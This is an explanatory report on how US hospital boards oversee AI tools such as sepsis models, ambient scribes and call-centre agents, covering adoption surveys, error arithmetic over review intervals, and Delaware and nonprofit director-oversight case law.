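# Governance of AI decision-making in health systems and the readiness of hospital boards

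## Hospital boards and the AI systems now in use

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance in a health system is the set of rules, committees and checks the organisation uses to choose AI tools, monitor their performance and withdraw them if they fail. A health system is an organisation that runs one or more hospitals, usually with clinics and sometimes with an insurance plan. Its executives and clinicians do most of the work of governing AI, but the board is legally responsible for the hospital, including its use of AI. The board's directors or trustees appoint the chief executive and oversee the organisation without running it day to day. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from the United States, where a large majority of hospitals now use AI in some form.

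### What a hospital board decides

American hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must meet federal conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021) requires each hospital to have an "effective governing body that is legally responsible for the conduct of the hospital". This body, the board, appoints the chief executive, who manages the hospital. It also directs the institutional plan, which must include an annual operating budget and at least three years of capital spending. The board appoints the medical staff, the doctors and other practitioners allowed to treat patients there, after considering existing members' recommendations. It approves their bylaws and holds them accountable for the quality of care.

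Clinicians remain responsible for treatment. The same rule requires every Medicare patient to be under the care of a physician or another listed practitioner, and hospitals admit patients only on a licensed practitioner's recommendation. Directors mostly see care in aggregate. In a survey of chief executives about their boards, the American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' trade body, found that the average health system board has 14 voting members and that clinical quality and patient safety are the measures boards use most (AHA, 2026).

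About two-thirds of American hospitals are nonprofit. Their trustees often run other organisations in the same community and receive little or no pay for board work. In *Trustee Roles and Responsibilities of Not-for-Profit Organizations* (2024), Scheinbart, a physician, and Potter, a former hospital trustee, call the line between governance and operations one of the hardest parts of the job. They think boards defer to management too often and should step in when a management decision threatens the organisation's existence. If trustees know that the information they receive is unreliable, the board may even have to replace the managers and run the hospital for a while.

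Very few software decisions will come near that threshold. For the rest, Ajay Gupta, board vice chair of Trinity Health Mid-Atlantic, a group of hospitals in Pennsylvania, Maryland and Delaware, gives trustees a more practical rule in the AHA podcast *How Boards Should Engage in AI Decision-Making*. He would keep the board out of the choice between two vendors. He considers whether to begin with clinical or administrative uses a strategic matter, on which the board should make sure management has a plan but usually need not make the choice itself. This is the conventional division of labour between boards and management. He also suggests asking who in the organisation is responsible for AI, since many hospitals had nobody in that role before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Gupta runs a company that sells AI to healthcare, so his insistence that hospitals must engage with the technology deserves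 some scepticism.

A single board can be responsible for many hospitals. The AHA distinguishes between the boards of whole systems, subsidiary hospitals within a system, and freestanding hospitals. Federal rules let a multi-hospital system use one governing body for all its hospitals if that body consults directly with the head of the medical staff at each one.

### Predictive AI, generative AI and AI agents

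Predictive AI gives a score or a class, such as a patient's risk of falling or of returning to hospital after discharge. A widely used example estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health record (EHR) software, released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The model combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes how it ran at four health systems, including the University of Michigan and Emory Healthcare. Every 15 minutes, it gave each patient in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100, and a score above a set threshold alerted staff. Epic counted 731 hospitals using this version in August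 2025.

Someone has to choose that threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed a setting of 14 and Emory a setting of 37. A lower number flags more patients and interrupts more nurses, so the choice affects care on every ward where the model runs. It is also the kind of decision that a board leaves to clinicians.

Generative AI produces text or other content. Most of the generative AI tools used in hospitals are built on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. The most common use is ambient documentation, in which software records the consultation with the patient's consent and drafts a note that the clinician reviews, edits and signs. The Cleveland Clinic, a system of 23 hospitals, began a full rollout to its outpatient clinicians in March 2025, and more than 4,000 of them were using the tool within four months.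 *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 4,800 have since used it, across over 3.5 million patient encounters. Several of the paper's authors work for the vendor, Ambience Healthcare, so its satisfaction scores call for more caution than its count of users. An executive sponsor group set the direction of the rollout and a project council ran it. Both were part of management rather than the board.

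An AI agent takes actions through other software. Gupta defines it as a language model connected to a system in which it can do something, such as order supplies. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, agents in the call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents*. Hospitals have automated clerical work for decades, but *Agentic AI in Dermatology* notes that older automation applies fixed logic to structured data, while an agent can read free text and handle situations that nobody programmed it for. Its difference from a drafting tool is just as important for oversight, because someone has to sign a draft note before it takes effect, while an agent's cancellation of an appointment affects the patient immediately.

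### Clinical and administrative decisions

Clinical decisions concern a patient's diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, while administrative decisions concern appointments, payment and the running of the organisation. Executives told Becker's Hospital Review that health systems have so far used most of their AI agents for administrative work. Eric Shelley, who runs information services at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, said that a reasonable rate of error is acceptable in coding and administrative work, but essentially none is acceptable in high-stakes clinical work.

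The distinction between clerical and clinical tools is useful for sorting them by risk, but some of the most heavily used tools do both kinds of work. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its locations. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Answering the phone is clerical work, but on a cancer line, which callers reach a nurse and how soon can affect their treatment.

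Ambient documentation is also both clinical and administrative, because other clinicians rely on the finished note and billing staff draw codes from it. The same is true of prior authorisation, the advance approval that an insurer requires before it will pay for some treatments, because a poorly drafted request can delay the treatment. A hospital that exempts everything labelled "administrative" from close review will therefore miss some clinical risks.

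### What hospitals reported in 2025

The best national figures come from the AHA's 2025 survey of hospital information technology, which Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. The AHA sent the questionnaire to the chief executives of 6,175 hospitals between April and October 2025 and asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's IT complete it. Among nonfederal acute care hospitals, 2,351 replied (a 55% response rate), and 2,203 gave answers complete enough to use. The researchers weighted the replies by hospital size, ownership, region and other traits to make them nationally representative.

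On that basis, 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind. For the first time, more hospitals used generative AI (77%) than predictive AI (69%). Two-thirds used both, and only 3% used predictive AI alone. Hospitals that named at least one use reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses listed.

The questionnaire groups AI uses by technology, but the table groups those that matter most for oversight by the type of decision they affect. In several rows, this grouping is a matter of judgement.

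| Use | Technology | Decision | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient documentation of visits | Generative | Both | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks, such as sepsis | Predictive | Clinical | 70% |
| Finding high-risk outpatients for follow-up | Predictive | Clinical | 59% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | Predictive | Clinical | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | Either | Clinical | 54% |
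| Scheduling | Predictive | Administrative | 53% |
| Simplifying or automating billing | Predictive | Administrative | 53% |
| Suggesting billing codes from the chart | Generative | Administrative | 45% |
| Drafting patient-portal messages | Generative | Both | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | Predictive | Clinical | 41% |
| Drafting discharge summaries | Generative | Clinical | 34% |
| Summarising charts for nursing handoff | Generative | Clinical | 33% |
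| Drafting prior authorisations | Generative | Both | 30% |

Some less common uses of AI may deserve more of a board's interest than ambient documentation, which gets more attention but at least has a clinician sign each note. Four in ten hospitals use AI to recommend treatments, for instance by finding similar patients and showing their outcomes. Nearly half use it to suggest billing codes, and a tool biased towards better-paid codes will apply that bias to every chart it processes. A nurse starting a shift may have little time to check an AI-generated summary against the patient's chart.

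The share of US hospitals using generative AI built into the electronic health record (EHR) nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports the 2024 figure, which comes from that year's AHA survey. Richwine and colleagues describe use in 2025 as more than double the 2024 figure, but this slightly overstates growth because the 2024 figure covered only tools built into the EHR. Use in 2025 still exceeded hospitals' own plans, which had pointed to a little over half.

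Hospitals in a health system were 12.7 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use any AI, after adjusting for size, location, finances and other traits. The gap was 16.3 points for generative AI and 24.4 for predictive AI. Some of the gap may come from the software and experience that systems provide. In the 2024 data, 38.5% of system hospitals used generative AI, compared with 16.3% of independents. But once Everson and colleagues also accounted for the EHR supplier and the hospital's history with predictive AI, independents were about as likely as system members to be using generative AI or planning to within a year.

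### Who supplies the tools

Hospitals buy AI from their EHR developer or other vendors, or build it themselves, and many do all three. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from their EHR developer, 68% had models from third parties and 55% had built their own. For generative AI, third parties were the most common source (85%), followed by EHR developers (61%) and the hospitals themselves (29%). Richwine and colleagues suspect that "self-developed" usually means a commercial model with some local adjustment, such as rewritten instructions.

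Where hospitals get their AI depends on the task. Of the hospitals that use AI to draft portal messages, 77% rely solely on their EHR developer, while 83% of those with a patient-facing chatbot get it entirely from other sources. Hospitals with AI from their EHR developer reported about 2.5 more uses than other adopters did. Convenience is probably the reason, since these tools are built into software that staff already use, but the survey cannot establish this.

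Epic supplies the EHR at just over half of American hospitals. More than 85% of its customers use some of its AI, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. The company sells separate sets of tools for clinicians, for billing and operations, and for patients, plus a platform on which hospitals can build their own agents. Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic's Emmie in MyChart* reports that patients of Ochsner Health in New Orleans have used the patient assistant, Emmie, to reschedule more than 14,900 appointments. In October 2026, Epic enabled its agents to look up information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications, according to Landi's *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026).

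A hospital can therefore acquire a lot of AI without setting out to buy any, and delaying its use also requires a decision. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, held off on 50 of Epic's AI features and planned to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*).

### Boards that already oversee AI

If a board is legally responsible for its hospital's conduct and the hospital uses AI, the board is already overseeing AI, well or badly, even if it never voted to do so. Buying the AI from a vendor does not obviously change this, since the federal rule makes the board responsible for services in the hospital "whether or not they are furnished under contracts". Directors will not necessarily learn about the AI from the budget. The institutional plan has to itemise large capital projects, and a feature that someone switches on under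 an existing software contract is unlikely to be among them.

The share of boards in this position is a little less certain than the 81% suggests. That figure counts hospitals, and one board may govern dozens of them. Independent hospitals, which usually have their own boards, are less likely to use AI. The adjusted gap of 12.7 points implies a rate of roughly 72% for an otherwise average independent hospital, and the true rate for independents is probably lower because they tend to lack the other traits associated with adoption. Hospitals that use AI may also have been more likely to answer the survey. In addition, the survey's definition of predictive AI includes APACHE IV, an older statistical score for intensive care patients that few directors would think of as AI. The 77% for generative AI does not depend on that definition.

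A separate survey, which counted health systems instead of individual hospitals, had similar results. Of the 233 systems that responded in the second quarter of 2025, 88% used AI internally, while 17% had a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*. From the two surveys together, it is safe to conclude that most boards oversee organisations that use AI. The AHA survey doesn't show whether directors know this, because it was answered by the person who knew the hospital's IT best, who is seldom a trustee.

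## How AI decisions outrun board review

Even a board that knows about every AI tool in its hospital cannot check the tools' individual decisions. A decision here means any output that people or other software act on, such as a risk score, a draft note or a cancelled appointment. One tool can make tens of thousands of these in a day, while most health system boards meet four times a year. Between meetings, vendors also update the tools and staff build new ones.

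### Decisions, changes and meetings

Epic's current sepsis model scores each patient every 15 minutes, which adds up to almost 29,000 scores a day in a hospital with 300 patients. A clerical AI agent at Intermountain Health sorted more than 150,000 reports of IT problems in five months, or about 1,000 a day, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

WellSpan Health, a nine-hospital system based in Pennsylvania, has a telephone agent that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, according to AHA's *Avoiding Missteps*. The system's own announcement, *WellSpan expands Hippocratic AI partnership to enhance operations and patient experience* (2026), reports 160,000 calls and 7,000 hours of conversation a month. If all 14 members of an average system board spent a five-hour meeting listening to different recordings, they would hear 70 hours, or 1% of one month's conversation.

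A health system's set of AI tools changes less often than the tools make decisions, but much more often than its board meets. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, its chief data and AI officer said in TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. At that pace, a board that meets quarterly would have at least 36 new features to consider each time. Intermountain aims to decide on AI proposals within 30 days, so a tool proposed just after a quarterly board meeting could be in use well before the next one.

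Some AI enters hospitals without anyone there proposing it. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer of the Chicago health system Rush, told a panel covered by Becker's Hospital Review that Workday, DocuSign and Epic now add AI to software hospitals have used for years, and that it simply turns on. One day, he said, DocuSign could summarise his contracts, although nobody at Rush had discussed the feature.

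The model underneath a product can also change while the product keeps its name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use that term for changes that materially affect a system's behaviour without public disclosure. Even disclosed changes can be frequent, as when the Chinese developer DeepSeek made ten documented releases under one model name in 19 months. A hospital cannot assume a newer model will be better at everything. Research reviewed in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that an update can improve average performance but introduce errors in cases the old version got right.

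Staff are another source of new tools. In *AI governance has to follow the work*, Josephson (2026) reports that a product manager at Oracle, which sells EHR software, described how AI could help someone build an application in a day. In *The VIBE-HI framework*, Alqheedan and Alzughaibi (2026) give a more extreme example, in which a researcher spent under ten minutes and less than two dollars building a platform for analysing proteins, without writing any of the code himself. They found no documented incident in healthcare from clinical software made this way, but think this is probably because the practice is so new.

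It is hard to tell how much AI gets into hospitals without approval. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Health care's emerging risk* that 72% of 250 health security and AI officials surveyed for the security company Imprivata said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from IT. Imprivata has a commercial interest in the problem, and the survey could count a hospital with one unapproved transcription app the same as a hospital with fifty.

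A tool can also fail because the hospital around it changes. In an experiment with a sepsis model at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the model's AUC fell from 0.73 to below 0.60 by the end of 2015. AUC measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (2022) attributes the drop to a new set of diagnosis codes and the centre's acquisition of several hospitals. Boards vote on acquisitions, but few directors would think to ask how an acquisition will affect a sepsis model.

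Boards meet rarely by comparison. Most system boards meet four times a year, typically for five hours or longer, while freestanding hospital boards meet 12 times for an hour or two, according to *The Trustee Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from South Dakota's hospital association (SDAHO). The figures come from the AHA's survey of 1,059 chief executives in late 2024. They imply that a typical system board meets for at least 20 hours a year and a freestanding one for 12 to 24, which has to cover finances, quality, executive pay and everything else. Most boards spend only a quarter to a half of that time in active discussion.

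### Counting faulty decisions

The cost of a delay is easy to estimate:

**faulty decisions before review = decisions per month × error rate × months until someone with authority learns of the fault**

If an update caused a telephone agent that handles 140,000 calls a month to mishandle 0.5% of them, the fault would affect 700 calls a month. The 0.5% is an illustrative assumption, and no one has measured such a rate for WellSpan's agent. If nobody with authority heard about the fault until the board's quarterly meeting, it would continue for up to three months, or a month and a half on average. The agent would mishandle up to 2,100 calls in that time, or 1,050 on average. If a manager who can switch the agent off checked it every week instead, the average would fall to about 80.

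| How often someone with authority checks | Faulty calls, on average | Faulty calls, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| Monthly | 350 | 700 |
| Weekly | about 80 | about 160 |
| Daily | about 12 | about 23 |

The formula counts all errors equally, so giving a caller the wrong directions to a clinic and failing to pass on a report of chest pain each count as one faulty call. It also assumes that every check finds the fault, which is optimistic for rare errors. A reviewer who listened to 100 random calls a week would hear no faulty call in about 60% of weeks, so the real delay could be several weeks unless the hospital checks more calls or has better ways to detect errors.

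### Why more meetings would not close the gap

A board that moved from quarterly to monthly meetings would cut the average number of faulty calls from 1,050 to 350, still far more than with a weekly check by a manager. Even daily board meetings would achieve nothing unless someone had examined the calls beforehand. If that person has the authority to stop the agent, there is no reason to wait for the board. If they don't, giving them that authority is much easier than assembling 14 directors every day.

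Larger groups are also slow to decide. Sudipto Srivastava, chief data and analytics officer at Montefiore Health System in New York, told the Becker's Hospital Review panel that a large governance structure is "built for deliberation, but it is not built for speed". He was talking about management's AI governance, and a board of part-time directors is likely to be even slower.

A large health system's board cannot realistically review every AI tool, let alone every AI decision. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, tracks 260 active AI tools, according to the AHA. Spending ten minutes on each would take 43 hours, about twice the 20 hours in four five-hour meetings, and some of the tools would have changed before the review was finished.

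A board has time to review classes of decisions, limits and results. It can decide that AI telephone agents may book appointments but must pass questions about symptoms to a nurse, and this rule then applies to every call. It can also limit how many calls an agent handles, how often it makes errors and how long a fault may go unnoticed. If those limits were 140,000 calls a month, a 0.5% error rate and one week, the directors would know that a fault should spoil no more than about 160 calls before someone acts. They can then ask for results that show whether managers kept within the limits.

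Management would normally propose the limits, since it knows the tools better than the board does. Limits such as a maximum error rate protect patients only if the hospital can measure errors accurately.

### What AI agents add

The formula suits a sepsis score better than an agent, because an agent can make several decisions in a single task. Oracle is working on agents that process incoming referrals. Josephson points out that calling this "automating intake" hides the difference between reading a document, suggesting where the patient should go, queuing the referral and updating the record. If each of those four steps went wrong independently in 0.5% of cases (again an assumed rate), about 2% of referrals would contain at least one error. A hospital that counted referrals instead of steps would underestimate its errors by a factor of four. Oracle intends clinicians or staff to take part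 in any consequential action, and they should catch some of these errors.

The steps may also cross departments. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, give the example of an insurance check that starts a claim, which then affects the insurer's review of the treatment and the patient's experience. They use "agent sprawl" to describe departments introducing agents separately, so that agents duplicate each other's work, nobody is sure who is accountable for them, and they keep permissions after the job that required them ends. Each department may have approved its own agent carefully without knowing what other departments' agents will do with that agent's output.

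Unclear ownership lengthens the delay in the formula. If the scheduling department and IT each think the other is watching an agent, a fault can continue until a patient complains. Old agents may also stay in place, since hospitals, Srivastava said, are "really good at addition" and "really bad at subtraction". He asked how Montefiore would make sure its agents were communicating with each other, and what would coordinate them.

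No one knows how often agents interfere with one another in hospitals. Prakash and colleagues report that their proposed controls cut incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance, but they simulated imaginary hospitals and assumed the probabilities. The potential for overlap is growing, though. In the Imprivata survey, 28% of health organisations regularly used agents and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Some health systems have so far chosen not to use autonomous clinical agents.

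An agent's errors can also take effect before anyone reads them. In 2024, a meeting agent from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. Bettelheim reports that it transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Nobody had a chance to review the summary before it was sent, so more frequent checks might have prevented a second breach, but not this one. For actions that are hard to reverse, restricting what an agent can do is more useful than finding its mistakes quickly.

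### Drug dispensing, laboratory tests and other fast work

Boards have never reviewed most of what hospitals do. A large hospital's pharmacy dispenses thousands of doses a day, and directors do not look at the prescriptions. They rely on licensed pharmacists, written procedures, a list of approved medicines and reports of serious errors. Before AI agents answered the telephone, people took the same calls and made mistakes too, and boards did not listen to those calls either.

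Laboratories have worked out mathematically how often to check fast work. They periodically test their analysers with control material, for which they know roughly what the result should be. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan* explains that if an analyser develops a fault between two controls, the laboratory may issue wrong results without noticing. A telephone agent that goes wrong between two reviews poses the same problem.

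Laboratories long ran controls once a day or once a shift out of habit. *Analytical Sigma metrics* traces the alternative to a 2008 model by Curt Parvin, which bases the frequency on the test's performance and the quality that patients' results require. One widely used version aims for at most one expected faulty result from an undetected fault, according to *Practical application of Westgard Sigma rules with run size*. In *Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays*, a study of several Chinese laboratories, the most precise tests could run for 1,000 patient samples between controls, and the least precise for only 45.

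At the assumed error rate of 0.5%, the same target would require a check on the telephone agent every 200 calls, or about 23 times a day. *Refining quality control strategies in highly automated laboratories* describes how some laboratories go further and hold back results until the next control has passed. A hospital can do the same with letters drafted by AI, but not with what an AI says to a patient in a live conversation.

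Laboratories do not always follow their own theory of quality control. *Internal quality control* reports that 54% of laboratories in a 2021 worldwide survey still ran controls once a day. Laboratories also have an advantage that most users of generative AI lack, because a control sample has an expected value. A telephone conversation can go well in many different ways, so checking one takes more time and judgement.

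Despite the speed and volume of AI decisions, boards can govern AI largely as they already govern a pharmacy or a laboratory, by setting policy and checking results. But AI differs from these services in how its errors spread, how visibly it changes and how much the hospital depends on the vendor.

AI errors are more likely to be correlated than those of individual pharmacists, who tend to make different mistakes at different times. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake with every similar patient at every hospital that uses it. When COVID-19 arrived, daily alerts from one sepsis model across 24 US hospitals rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. Some of the increase was appropriate because the remaining patients were sicker,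 but some may have come from the model performing worse on the new mix of patients.

An error in an AI model can harm patients in many hospitals at once, as can a contaminated batch of a drug. A pharmacist can use the batch number to find and withdraw the drug, but AI models often lack a reliable equivalent. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that supply models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model customers receive is the one in its safety evaluations. Six of the nine have terms of service that restrict or could discourage independent performance testing. The study covered only public information, so a large health system may be able to get more by contract.

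A hospital can keep its own record of which version of a tool is in use and reassess the tool when its version, data or workflow changes, as *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends. This helps with updates the vendor announces but does little about unannounced ones, because the hospital's record will show the same version before and after.

Replacing an EHR system is usually far harder than changing the supplier of a common drug. In a small 2026 survey of more than 60 technology leaders at medium and large health systems, 74% said that relying on their EHR vendor's plans for AI was holding them back. A quarter of the systems managed between four and seven AI vendors, and only 4% had enough IT staff and other resources to sustain that oversight, according to TechTarget's *Balancing health AI management with growing vendor sprawl*. A hospital may find a fault in a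 vendor's model within a day but have to wait weeks for the vendor to fix it. In the meantime, it must restrict the tool, switch it off or accept the errors.

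## What the law requires of hospital directors

American law mainly requires directors to make sure that news of serious problems can reach them, and to act on it when it does. It does not require them to review individual AI decisions. The leading cases come from Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts in other states often draw on Delaware decisions. None of the leading cases is about AI, so lawyers have to reason from cases about ice cream, aircraft and payments to doctors. As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

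### Care, loyalty and oversight

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and use reasonable judgement. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the organisation and not for themselves. Under the business judgement rule, judges will not second-guess a decision that turns out badly so long as the directors reached it in good faith and by a rational process. The rule would normally protect a board that approved an AI tool after a proper discussion, even if the tool later failed.

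The law treats directors who made no decision at all differently. The Delaware Court of Chancery considered their duties in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that faced criminal charges over payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have known about the payments. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, accepted that directors never hear about most of what a company does and cannot know all of it in detail. But he said they must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system, so that they learn in time about its performance and its compliance with the law. Allen thought Caremark's directors had probably done this. He approved a settlement that gave the shareholders little beyond a new compliance committee of four directors, which had to meet at least four times a year.

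Directors can breach this duty of oversight by failing to set up any reporting system, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it, for instance by ignoring its warnings, which lawyers call red flags. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that only a sustained or systematic failure shows the bad faith that liability requires. It also treated the failure as a breach of the duty of loyalty, not the duty of care. This matters because a Delaware company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

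*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known claim of the first kind of failure. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board minutes showed no sign that anyone had told the directors. The board had no committee on food safety, no requirement that managers report on it and no schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell pointed to its safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, and to managers' regular briefings to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that none of this amounted to a system for informing the board about food safety, which was "essential and mission critical" for a company that made little besides ice cream. The court let the suit go ahead but did not find the directors liable.

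### A sepsis model whose missed cases never reach the board

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model starts missing more cases than it did in testing. The quality department reports this to the chief medical officer every month. Nobody tells the board, and several patients die before a manager switches the model off.

Whether the directors had failed to set up a reporting system would depend on what other information they received. If the board had no committee for patient safety and received no regular safety reports, the case would look a lot like Blue Bell's. The monthly reports that stopped at the chief medical officer would then be evidence against the directors that nothing required managers to pass bad news to the board.

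Most hospital boards receive regular reports on quality, though. If the board in the example had a quality committee that reviewed deaths, infections and serious errors, a claim would probably fail even if no report had ever mentioned AI. The *Marchand* judges asked whether the board had tried to create a system, and they expressly declined to examine how well it worked. The plaintiff would have to argue that AI is a central risk in its own right and needs separate reports. That is arguable for a model that scores every patient on every ward, but a court could easily see the model as one part of patient safety, which the board was already monitoring.

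A claim that the directors ignored red flags would fail more simply, because they never saw any. Ignorance protects directors only to a point, since a board that arranges never to hear about patient safety breaches its duty by failing to meet the reporting requirement.

The executives would face more legal risk than the directors because the executives had the reports. In *Marchand*, the court also revived a claim that two Blue Bell executives had knowingly disregarded the contamination risk.

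If the monthly figures had reached the board, the directors would still have needed a way to interpret them. Every sepsis model misses cases. A hospital that sets its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases has accepted that the model will miss the other 40%, so the tool may be working as intended even when it misses cases. A rise well above the accepted rate, or a death that clinicians trace to the model, is a much clearer warning. A board that has approved a limit in advance can tell the difference, but it will also find it harder to explain why it did nothing when the tool exceeded that limit.

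### Why oversight claims rarely succeed

Allen called the theory behind these claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Part of the difficulty is procedural. Shareholders who bring an oversight claim are usually suing on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, and the decision to sue normally belongs to the board. To sue without the board's approval, they have to show from specific facts that too few directors could judge the matter impartially, and they must do so before they can question witnesses or demand most documents. In *Marchand*, the lower court had dismissed the claim against the executives because the plaintiff had cast enough doubt on the impartiality of only seven directors, and he needed eight.

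The other difficulty is proving bad faith. On August 13, 2026, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over a door plug that blew out of an airliner in January 2024 and left eight people with minor injuries. The shareholders had devoted 95 pages to warnings from three years of board reports. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), the judge, Morgan Zurn, found that many of these warnings described business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, rather than breaches of the law, and that others had no connection with the door plug. In some cases the directors knew that regulators had sent the company notices, but the complaint did not show that they knew what the notices were about.

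One alleged red flag that is particularly relevant to hospitals was that Boeing workers had been certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly. The board learned that the problem had barely changed from 2021 to 2023 and that efforts to fix it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn did not regard this as a red flag, because management was investigating the causes, retraining staff and reporting on its work. By the same reasoning, directors who heard that a sepsis model was underperforming and that managers were retuning it would be fairly safe, even if the retuning had not yet worked.

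The distinction between business risk and legal risk would also help directors. A model that misses cases is a serious clinical problem but not necessarily a violation of the law. A report that staff were recording patients illegally would be closer to what the Delaware courts mean by a red flag.

Boeing expanded its reporting to the board after two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019 (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). An oversight suit over the company's earlier safety failures survived a motion to dismiss and ended in 2021 in one of the largest settlements of its kind (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026). The court dismissed the later suit, in which the volume of reporting was the directors' best defence. This should reassure directors who worry that asking for more reports will create evidence against them. *Boeing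 Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, takes the ruling as a sign that the courts are becoming more protective of boards.

Courts do allow some claims to proceed. In September 2025, the Court of Chancery allowed one against former directors and officers of Teligent, a generic drug maker that, according to the complaint, went bankrupt after failing to oversee its regulatory risks. Teligent's industry was heavily regulated, and its board had made no committee responsible for those risks, according to Morris James' *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2026). The judge described the alleged facts as "about as close to an utter failure" as it gets, as quoted in Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Chapter 11 Administrators Caremark Claims*. The parties were still litigating in August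 2026. Another claim, over sexual misconduct, survived in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). But trials are so rare that a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog describes one involving Meta, in July 2025, as perhaps the first ever against a public company's director.

### Nonprofit and public hospitals

Delaware's rules apply directly to for-profit hospital chains incorporated there. Nonprofit hospitals are governed by their own state's law and have no shareholders to sue on their behalf. The state attorney general can usually sue the directors, as can the hospital under new leadership, and some states also let members or fellow directors sue. Attorneys general have limited staff and tend to pursue trustees who enrich themselves, so a nonprofit board that was merely inattentive faces less risk from lawsuits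 than Boeing's board did.

This can change if the hospital runs out of money. The D&O Diary's *An Alarming Liability Award Against Not for Profit Organizations Directors and Officers* (2015) warns nonprofit directors that creditors can sue them, using the example of the Lemington Home for the Aged, a Pittsburgh nursing home. The home went bankrupt in 2005, and a committee of its creditors sued its officers and directors. A jury found 15 of them jointly liable for $2.25 million.

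*In re Lemington Home for the Aged* (2015), the opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, explains what the directors did wrong. State inspectors had cited the home for deficiencies at almost three times the average rate. An independent review in 2001 urged the board to replace the administrator. The board obtained a $178,000 grant to find a successor, never used it for that purpose, and left the administrator in charge even after she began working part-time, which state law did not allow. The judges upheld the verdict against the directors but cancelled the punitive damages, because nobody had shown that the directors acted out of malice or self-interest.

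The Lemington directors lost on the duty of care, without any finding that they were disloyal. In *Order Amending Opinion*, an earlier ruling in the same case, Vanaskie (2011) explained that Pennsylvania holds directors liable for ordinary negligence, whereas Delaware requires gross negligence. A trustee in Pennsylvania could therefore lose a case that a Boeing director would win. In the sepsis example, suppose outside reviewers had twice told the board that the executive in charge of the model was incompetent, and the board had kept him without investigating. A plaintiff in Delaware would have to prove bad faith, while a jury in Pennsylvania might only have to decide whether a person of ordinary prudence would have acted.

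The federal Volunteer Protection Act shields unpaid trustees of nonprofits from many negligence claims by outsiders, but not from claims by the nonprofit itself. In a bankruptcy, creditors can take control of the nonprofit's own claims, as happened at Lemington.

The Delaware cases apply even less directly to public hospitals. State or local law sets their boards' duties, and governmental immunity often limits claims for damages. Directors who neglect their work are more likely to answer to voters, or to the officials who appointed them, than to a court.

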